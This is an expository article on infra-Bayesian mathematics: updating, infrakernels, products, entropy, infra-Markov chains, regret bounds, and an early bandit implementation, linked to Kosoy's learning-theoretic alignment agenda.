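The pullback turns a belief about the outputs, in Y, into the least informative belief about the inputs, in X, that agrees with it. Its set contains every a-measure on X that g maps into H. Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of an even roll is between 0.4 and 0.6, and has a ticket that pays 1 for a six, 0.5 for a two or a four, and nothing for an odd number. In the worst case, even numbers have a chance of 0.4 and sixes never come up, so the ticket is worth 0.2. The functional definition gives the same number. It uses the best payoff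 that depends only on g(x) and never exceeds the ticket's, which here is 0.5 for any even roll and nothing for an odd one.

Pushing the pullback forward returns the original belief, but pushing a belief forward and then pulling it back can lose information, since a belief about evenness doesn't distinguish a two from a six. The pullback also requires that the belief about Y not depend on outputs that g never produces, and that the inputs that g sends to any compact set of outputs form a compact set. If g sent every natural number to the same output, the pullback would be total ignorance about the number, which is not an infradistribution.

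### Choices in stages

A Markov kernel assigns a probability distribution over y to each x, such as a forecast of tomorrow's weather given today's. An infrakernel K assigns each x an infradistribution K(x) over Y, and has to meet three conditions:

1. A single Lipschitz constant works for every K(x).
2. If the inputs xₙ converge to x, then K(xₙ)(f) converges to K(x)(f) for every payoff f.
3. For any compact set of inputs and any ε > 0, a single compact set is an ε-almost-support of every corresponding K(x).

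Infrakernels are almost the same as bounded continuous maps from X into □Y, but an infrakernel can be discontinuous. For example, let X consist of the inputs 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Let K(1/n) be the earlier hₙ(c) = min(c, c/2 + n), and let K(0) be the plain belief h(c) = c. Then K meets all three conditions but is discontinuous at 0. If one also requires b-uniformity over each compact set of inputs, infrakernels are exactly the bounded continuous maps.

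The semidirect product joins a belief h about x to an infrakernel K, and gives a belief about the pair:

(h⋉K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(y ↦ f(x, y)))

The formula describes Murphy choosing in stages, and it is evaluated from the inside out. For example, suppose the chance of snow tomorrow is in [0.3, 0.7], and the chance that a train runs on time is in [0.2, 0.6] if it snows and in [0.8, 0.9] if it doesn't. A ticket pays 1 if the train is on time. Once the weather is known, Murphy picks the lower end of the relevant interval, so the ticket is worth 0.2 in snow and 0.8 otherwise. Murphy anticipates this and makes snow as likely as possible, so the ticket's value before the weather is known is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38.

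In terms of sets, Murphy chooses an a-measure (m, b) from H and, for each x, an a-measure from K(x). The measures combine as in an ordinary joint distribution. The combined b term is the first b plus the second-stage b terms, each weighted by the mass that m puts on its x.

Projecting the semidirect product onto y gives the pushforward of h through K. If x indexes a list of hypotheses and h is an ordinary prior, the pushforward is the usual mixture of the hypotheses. If h is a credal set of priors, the result is an infraprior.

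Adding a second stage leaves the belief about x unchanged, as one would expect, if every K(x) is C-additive. A payoff that depends only on x is already a constant by the second stage, and K(x) must value a constant c at exactly c. Suppose x is a fair coin, and a bet pays 2 on heads and 0 on tails, so it is worth 1. Add a second stage in which y has only one possible outcome and K(x)(c) = min(c, 0.5c + 0.5). This stage reduces the payoff of 2 to 1.5, so the bet is worth only 0.75.

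C-additivity also makes infinite products well defined, which the theory needs for histories that never end. Appel replaces a payoff that depends on an infinite sequence with one that depends on only the first n stages, assuming the worst about the later stages within some compact sets. If every stage is C-additive, the values converge as n goes to infinity, and the limit doesn't depend on the choice of compact sets. Projecting the infinite product onto the first n stages gives the ordinary n-stage product.

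Appel showed that C-additivity is sufficient for this, but did not know whether it was necessary. *Proofs Theorem 1*, a later post that reuses many of the December proofs, constructs infinite products of inframeasures under other conditions. Each stage must be 1-Lipschitz and must never assign a constant a value lower than the constant itself, and lower semicontinuity replaces continuity in x. For infradistributions in the December sense, which have h(0) = 0, the 1-Lipschitz condition and the condition on constants together still imply C-additivity.

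### Products and the order of choices

The direct product h₁ × h₂ is the semidirect product in which K(x) is h₂ for every x. Murphy has the same options for y whatever x is, but can still choose among them after seeing x, so the order of the factors matters.

Let x be a fair coin, let y be a coin about which the agent knows nothing, and let the payoff be 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If x comes first, Murphy sees how it landed and sets y to the other side, so the payoff is worth 0. If y comes first, Murphy must choose a side before the fair coin is flipped, so the payoff is worth 1/2. The right order depends on what the agent is modelling. x should come first if an opponent sets y after looking at x, and y should come first if it is a coin already lying in a sealed envelope.

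The free product treats the two factors symmetrically. It is the supremum of their pullbacks to the space of pairs, so it contains every a-measure on pairs that projects into both original sets. For two fair coins, this allows any correlation that keeps each coin fair, including one where they always land on opposite sides. If a match pays 1, its worst-case expected value is therefore 0 under the free product, compared with 1/2 under the direct product, which treats the coins as independent.

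The free product exists if each factor is homogeneous or 1-Lipschitz, since each then contains an ordinary probability distribution with b = 0. If both factors are C-additive, projecting either the free product or the direct product onto a factor's space gives back that factor unchanged.

Neither product is quite right for two unrelated coins that each have an unknown bias. Suppose both chances of heads lie in [0.3, 0.7] and the payoff is again 1 for a match:

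| How Murphy can choose | Value of a match |
|---|---|
| Direct product, in either order | 0.3 |
| One fixed bias for each coin, independent flips | 0.42 |
| Free product | 0 |

In the direct product, Murphy adjusts the later coin's bias to how the earlier one landed, so the chance of a match is never above 0.3. If Murphy has to fix both biases in advance, the worst choice is 0.3 for one coin and 0.7 for the other, which gives a match with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

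Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, describe a programming language that can express the middle row. The standard way to compose programs that return credal sets also depends on order, for the same reason as Appel's direct product. Their language gives every source of Knightian uncertainty a name, and Murphy must choose a value for each name once, without seeing any coin flips. A program then corresponds to a function that maps each choice of values to a probability distribution. Two independent parts of a program that share no names give the same credal set in either order.

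The main example begins with a fair coin. Heads leads to a Knightian choice between red and green, and tails to one between red and blue. If both choices have the same name, Murphy can produce red for certain, an even split between green and blue, or a mixture of these. With separate names, Murphy can also produce an even split between red and blue. If red scores 0, green 10 and blue −10, the expected score is exactly 0 with one name but can fall to −5 with two. In Appel's terms, Murphy has to choose before the coin flip when there is one name, but can choose after it when there are two.

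Names also seem hard to avoid. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024), which introduced the theory behind the language, shows that without names, free reordering and the usual rules for "if" statements would force the one-name and two-name programs to be equal. It also proves that composing programs with names never gives a larger credal set than the standard method. The theory covers finitely many outcomes and ordinary probability distributions, so it corresponds to crisp infradistributions and has no counterpart to b. Exact bounds can also take a lot of computation, because a program with k names requires checking 2ᵏ settings.

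### Entropy

The Shannon entropy of a probability distribution is the average amount of information it takes to report an outcome. Appel extends it to infradistributions over finitely many outcomes and measures it in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For a crisp infradistribution, it is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set. If a coin's chance of heads lies in [0.1, 0.3], the entropy is highest at 0.3:

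−0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ 0.611 nats

This is also the smallest worst-case average message length. A code that suits a distribution q uses −ln q(i) nats to report outcome i. The code for a 0.3 chance of heads uses 1.204 nats for heads and 0.357 for tails, which averages 0.611 nats if the chance really is 0.3 and 0.441 if it is 0.1. The code for a 0.1 chance averages 0.325 nats if the chance is 0.1, but 0.765 if it is 0.3. No code averages below 0.611 nats for every coin in the interval.

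For infradistributions in general, Appel defines entropy through the behaviour of h near the constant payoff 1:

H(h) = −sup { dh(1; ln q) : q }

Here q ranges over distributions that give every outcome a positive probability, and dh(1; ln q) is the rate at which h changes as the payoff moves from 1 in the direction of ln q. This rate depends only on the minimal points with λ + b = 1, because only those points give the payoff 1 a value of 1. The entropy is the highest λ·H(μ) among these points, where H(μ) is the ordinary entropy of μ.

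In a cohomogeneous infradistribution, all minimal points have λ + b = 1, so the formula takes all of them into account. In other infradistributions, it can ignore minimal points that greatly affect expected values. For example, the agent may be sure of heads unless Murphy switches to a fair coin, which adds 0.01 to the agent's expected utility. The fair coin has λ + b = 1.01, so the formula ignores it and gives an entropy of 0, as if heads were certain, even though a bet that returns 1 on heads has an expected value of only 0.51. Appel suspects that entropy is relevant only for cohomogeneous infradistributions.

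Many familiar properties of entropy carry over. The entropy never exceeds the logarithm of the number of outcomes, and applying a function to the outcome never increases it. For crisp infradistributions, the entropy of a direct product is the sum of the entropies of its factors. Reversing the order of the factors can produce a different belief, but the entropy stays the same. In the comments on the post, Appel and Kosoy added an analogue for crisp infradistributions of the KL-divergence, which measures the extra message length that results from using a code suited to the wrong distribution.

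## Updating, Markov processes and the role in learning theory

In the coin game, the agent had to remember what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. The December post's update rule builds this in. It uses a likelihood function L, where L(x) is the chance that outcome x would produce the observation, and an off-event utility g, which gives the payoff in the cases that the observation has ruled out. If f is the payoff in the cases that remain, the updated belief is

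(h|L,g)(f) = [h(Lf + (1−L)g) − h((1−L)g)] / [h(L + (1−L)g) − h((1−L)g)]

The first term, h(Lf + (1−L)g), is the value, before the observation, of a complete plan that yields f if the observation occurs and g if it doesn't. The formula then subtracts one number and divides by another, neither of which depends on f. The agent therefore ranks its remaining options as it would have ranked the complete plans in advance, provided g is what it would really have received if the observation had not occurred.

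### The choice of off-event utility

Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and the agent's credal set consists of P = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), Q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and their mixtures. The agent learns that c did not happen, so L is 1 on a and b and 0 on c. It holds a bet that pays 1 on a and 0 on b.

With g = 0, the complete plan is worth 0.1 under P and 0.6 under Q, so h(Lf) = 0.1. The observation has probability 0.2 under P and 0.8 under Q, so h(L) = 0.2. The updated value is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which is the chance of a under P once c is excluded. With g = 1, the plan is worth 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 under P and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 under Q, so Murphy now prefers Q. Subtracting h(1−L) = 0.2 from 0.8 and dividing by 1 − 0.2 gives 0.75, which is the chance of a under Q once c is excluded.

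| Method | Bet on a | Bet on b |
|---|---|---|
| Update with g = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Update with g = 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Condition P and Q separately, take the lower value | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When g = 0, the agent gets nothing if the observation fails. Its worst case is therefore P, which determines both values in the first row even though it gave the observation a low probability. When g = 1, the agent gets 1 if the observation fails, so the worst case is Q, which then determines both values. Appel considers g = 1 the more sensible choice for an agent that doesn't care what happens in the excluded cases. The denominator of the formula takes the place of the probability of the observation. It is the lowest probability in the set, 0.2, when g = 0, and the highest, 0.8, when g = 1.

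Updating preserves few of the properties that make infradistributions easy to handle. In this example, updating with g = 1 turns P into an a-measure with λ = 0.25 and b = 0.75, so the credal set is no longer crisp. The result is still cohomogeneous, because updates with g = 1 always preserve cohomogeneity. Updates with g = 0 always preserve homogeneity.

When an agent learns something about the world, dynamic consistency requires g to be its actual utility. In a follow-up post of April 2021, Appel argues that an agent weighing its own actions can instead use g = 1, because it stops caring about what would have happened had it acted otherwise. Appel applies this to a standard objection to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what the action is evidence for. In the example, going left yields 0.4 and going right yields 0.5, but a cosmic ray may flip the agent's choice and damage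 the agent, which yields 0. The agent assigns 99.9% probability to going left and 0.1% to a ray sending it right. An evidential agent therefore treats going right as proof of a cosmic ray, so it goes left and gets 0.4 instead of 0.5.

Without rescaling, the update with g = 1 gives going left a value of 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006 and going right a value of 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The agent goes right only because it was so sure that it wouldn't. By the same reasoning, an agent confident that it would never launch nuclear weapons would launch them. Appel's remedy is to add Knightian uncertainty about the agent's own action. Adding a second distribution, in which the agent almost certainly goes right and a ray sends it left with probability 0.001, lowers the value of going right to 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005 and leaves the value of going left at 0.4006. The agent still goes right,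 but now it does so because that path yields more utility.

### Updating a belief that has stages

In ordinary probability theory, the disintegration theorem splits any joint distribution over x and y into a distribution over x and a conditional distribution over y for each x. Infradistributions can't always be split like this. In the earlier example of a fair coin x and a coin y already lying in a sealed envelope, a match was worth 1/2. If the agent described this belief as a fair x followed by an infrakernel K, each K(x) would have to allow both sides of y. Murphy could then choose y after seeing x, and a match would be worth 0. Kosoy had conditions under which a split exists, but Appel left them for a later post.

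The Infra-Disintegration Theorem concerns beliefs that already have the form h⋉K, a first-stage belief followed by an infrakernel. It states that after an update they still have this form, h′⋉K′. Each K′(x) is K(x) updated in the usual way, with L and g restricted to that x. The new first-stage belief uses two auxiliary functions. β(x) is the value that K(x) gives to receiving g in the excluded cases and 0 otherwise. α(x) is how much that value rises if the agent receives 1 instead of 0 when the observation occurs. Then

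h′(f) = [h(αf + β) − h(β)] / [h(α + β) − h(β)]

In the earlier train example, the chance of snow was in [0.3, 0.7], and the chance of an on-time train was in [0.2, 0.6] with snow and [0.8, 0.9] without. Suppose the agent hasn't seen the weather but hears that the train was on time, and uses g = 1, which assigns a payoff of 1 to a late train. The worst case for that payoff is the highest chance of an on-time train, so β is 0.4 with snow and 0.1 without, and α is 0.6 with snow and 0.9 without. If f is a bet on snow, αf + β is 1 with snow and 0.1 without, so h(αf + β) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. Subtracting h(β) = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19 and dividing by h(α + β) − h(β) = 1 − 0.19 = 0.81 gives the bet's updated value, 0.18/0.81 ≈ 0.22, down from 0.3 before the news. By the same calculation, the value of a bet against snow rises from 0.3 to 0.39/0.81 ≈ 0.48.

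The theorem also gives the update for an infraprior. "Snow" and "no snow" can be read as two hypotheses about the train, and the interval [0.3, 0.7] as a set of priors. If the agent had an ordinary prior of 0.5, h would be linear, β would cancel, and the formula would reduce to h(αf)/h(α). The bet on snow would be worth 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4. This is the Bayes-like rule of the August post, which updates each hypothesis separately and weights it by the "probability" α that it gave to the observation. With an infraprior, β need not cancel, because Murphy can use a different prior in each term. In the bet against snow, the worst prior for αf + β is 0.7, while the worst prior for β alone is 0.3. To reweight its hypotheses, the agent therefore needs both their likelihoods and the value expected under each one in the cases that did not happen.

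Appel uses the theorem to justify the update rule for uncertain evidence as well. Starting from the rule for observations that definitely did or did not occur, one can add a second stage that outputs "seen" with probability L(x) and "not seen" otherwise, update on "seen", and project back onto x. This gives the general formula for continuous L.

K′ is not quite an infrakernel. It is defined only where α(x) > 0, and its Lipschitz constants may grow without bound as α(x) approaches 0, because rescaling divides by ever smaller numbers. The joint belief is still well behaved, because the x with α(x) near 0 have little weight.

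### Infra-Markov processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent acting over time, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. An infra-MDP has a Polish space of states S, a Polish space of actions A, an infradistribution over the starting state, and a crisp infrakernel from S × A to S. In an infra-POMDP, the agent can't see the state directly. The infrakernel instead goes from S × A to S × O, where O is a space of observations, so each step produces a new state and an observation. The transitions are crisp, hence C-additive, so repeated semidirect products extend to infinite histories. The December post only defines these processes, but it proves one substantial theorem about chains without actions.

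Many ordinary Markov chains converge to a stationary distribution, which a further step leaves unchanged. Theorem 3 gives a similar result for a crisp infrakernel K from X to itself, where X is a space whose metric never exceeds 1. Suppose that, for some c < 1 and all x and x′, the Hausdorff distance between the credal sets of K(x) and K(x′) is at most c·d(x, x′). Then K has exactly one stationary crisp infradistribution, and repeatedly applying K to any crisp infradistribution converges to it.

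For example, suppose a chain has two states, A and B, at distance 1. The chance that the next state is B lies in [0.2, 0.4] from A and in [0.5, 0.7] from B. These intervals are 0.3 apart in Hausdorff distance, so the condition holds with c = 0.3. If the current chance of B is p, the chance after one step is at least 0.2(1−p) + 0.5p = 0.2 + 0.3p and at most 0.4 + 0.3p. A chain that starts in A therefore has a chance of B in [0.2, 0.4] after one step, [0.26, 0.52] after two and [0.278, 0.556] after three. The bounds converge to the solutions of l = 0.2 + 0.3l and u = 0.4 + 0.3u, which are 2/7 and 4/7, or about 0.286 and 0.571.

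Murphy could reach both ends of this interval with fixed transition probabilities, but that isn't true in general. Suppose the probability of moving to B is in [0.6, 0.8] from A and the probability of staying in B is in [0.1, 0.3]. Chains with fixed transition probabilities then have stationary probabilities of B from 0.4 to 0.533, but the stationary infradistribution allows anything from 0.267 to 0.667. To make B likely at a given time, Murphy makes it unlikely one step before, likely two steps before, and so on. The theorem therefore suits an environment whose rules may shift within known limits, but its bounds can be much too wide when the rules are unknown but constant.

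The condition fails for a chain that alternates forever between A and B, because the two states stay at distance 1. If distances shrink only over several steps, one can treat those steps as a single kernel. When K is an ordinary continuous function that moves points closer together, the theorem reduces to Banach's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove the general case.

It also covers infinite state spaces. Suppose that at each step a counter resets to 0 with probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise goes up by 1. From every state, the probability of moving to 0 is at least 0.1, so the condition holds with c = 0.9. In the long run, the counter is at least 10 when the last ten steps had no reset, which has probability between 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

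Researchers in imprecise probability study such systems as imprecise Markov chains. For finitely many states, their convergence theorems typically depend on which states the chain can reach, while Appel's depends on whether a distance shrinks. Domain theory, the mathematics of partial information, suggests a third approach, and Aryal and colleagues point to a 2026 treatment of credal sets in that framework by Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian. One can start from total ignorance and let each step narrow it. In the first two-state chain, the interval [0, 1] shrinks to [0.2, 0.7], then to [0.26, 0.61], and again approaches [2/7, 4/7]. In the alternating chain, it stays at [0, 1], although a probability of exactly 1/2 is also stationary. The approach therefore finds the least informative stationary belief but does not show whether it is the only one. It has no starting point for the counter,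 because total ignorance about a natural number is not an infradistribution.

### Guarantees for learning agents

nLab lists infra-Bayesianism as part of Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic Agenda, a research programme in AI alignment. The programme seeks provable guarantees for learning agents, including those whose hypotheses don't contain the true environment. Appel has described the kind of guarantee that infra-Bayesianism offers. Knowing that a given hypothesis is true would secure some minimum expected payoff. If an agent can learn a class of such hypotheses, then for every one that is true, a sufficiently patient agent does at least about as well as that minimum.

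Learning theorists express such results as bounds on regret, which is an agent's total shortfall from a standard. In the infra-Bayesian version, the standard is the best expected payoff that a true hypothesis guarantees. If an option pays 1 with a probability known only to be between 0.4 and 0.8, and no other option guarantees more, the standard is 0.4 per round. A useful bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

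The April 2021 follow-up makes the most direct use of the December post. It uses semidirect products, pullbacks and infinite products to translate between hypotheses in the form of infra-POMDPs and hypotheses that map an agent's whole policy to a belief about its history. Appel developed the later conditions for infinite products for these translations, because the December conditions did not allow for contradictory beliefs or certain discontinuities. By then Appel thought the two posts on inframeasure theory held up "quite well in retrospect", but called their companion on decision theory "somewhat embarrassing" because of its heavy machinery.

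The later work on regret needs much less of this mathematics. In 2024 Kosoy proved bounds for a variant of linear bandits. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the outcome; in a linear bandit, the options are related in a simple way. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the decision-estimation theory of Foster and colleagues, a general account of regret in bandits and reinforcement learning, to hypotheses that assign each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. These sets are crisp infradistributions, so the hypotheses don't use the b terms that distinguish general infradistributions from credal sets. The bounds are slightly looser than those of the original theory, and readers don't need to know infra-Bayesianism to follow the paper.

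Its algorithm works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has some wealth, and the market's prediction is a compromise between the hypotheses, weighted by wealth. A hypothesis bets only if the prediction lies outside its set, and it then backs the nearest distribution inside. Suppose a hypothesis puts a coin's chance of heads in [0.3, 0.7]. If the market predicts 0.5, the hypothesis neither gains nor loses. If the market predicts 0.2, the hypothesis backs 0.3, and its wealth grows by about 23% on heads and shrinks by about 6% on tails. A hypothesis can therefore gain influence on the points it covers without having to predict everything else. Kosoy found the similarity to Garrabrant induction, a market-based method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, encouraging because both theories grew out of work on reasoning with limited computation.

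A regret bound limits how much experience an agent needs, but the computation may still be infeasible. Kosoy had no efficient algorithm for the 2024 bandits and thought this was probably because nobody had got around to finding one.

### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian program on a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only possible rewards. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky and an ordinary prior over which arm is better. The Bayesian agents have a prior over both the type of world and the better arm.

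| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than the Bayesian agent only when the Bayesian agent's prior is badly wrong, and with the right prior the two do equally well. Thompson sampling, in which an agent explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its current beliefs, hardly helps a Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, which still has a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

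In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution reduces its reward. The better arm yields 0.4 more per round on average, so a median regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 choices of the worse arm. This regret is measured against an agent that knows the true world, a stricter standard than the one in the theoretical bounds. The worse arm yields an average of 0.3 per round whether or not the world is risky, and the infra-Bayesian agent gets about that much. Whether this is good performance depends on whether the designer had reason to think the world was safe. If so, a prior over the two kinds of world would have reflected that reason.

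Aryal and colleagues also ran the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box with 10 only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing 1. The agent takes only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.55, which is optimal. But the program gives the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the agent has nothing to learn.

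All of these problems have finitely many outcomes and no changing state. They use the a-measures and the update rule, but not the non-compact spaces, infrakernels or Markov processes of the December post. Aryal and colleagues list continuous state spaces and large hypothesis classes as open problems, and say that work on multi-step decisions is under way.

### Learning the theory

Commenting on the introduction by Diffractor and Vanessa, one reader named the sequence a favourite among the agent-foundations work of 2020 "without actually understanding it". Another reader, commenting on the decision-theory post, found the definitions hard to follow without knowing their purpose and asked for a worked example of an update. Appel agreed that much of that post's formalism would become more elegant with time, but still recommended "Basic Inframeasure Theory".

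Appel later planned a continually updated textbook and wrote a set of exercises from which readers could reconstruct much of the theory. He thought this was a better way to learn than "slogging through the old posts". Appel and Kosoy now send newcomers to Gelb's introduction rather than the original sequence, partly because they did not write the sequence to teach. They say it still contains some results that appear nowhere else.
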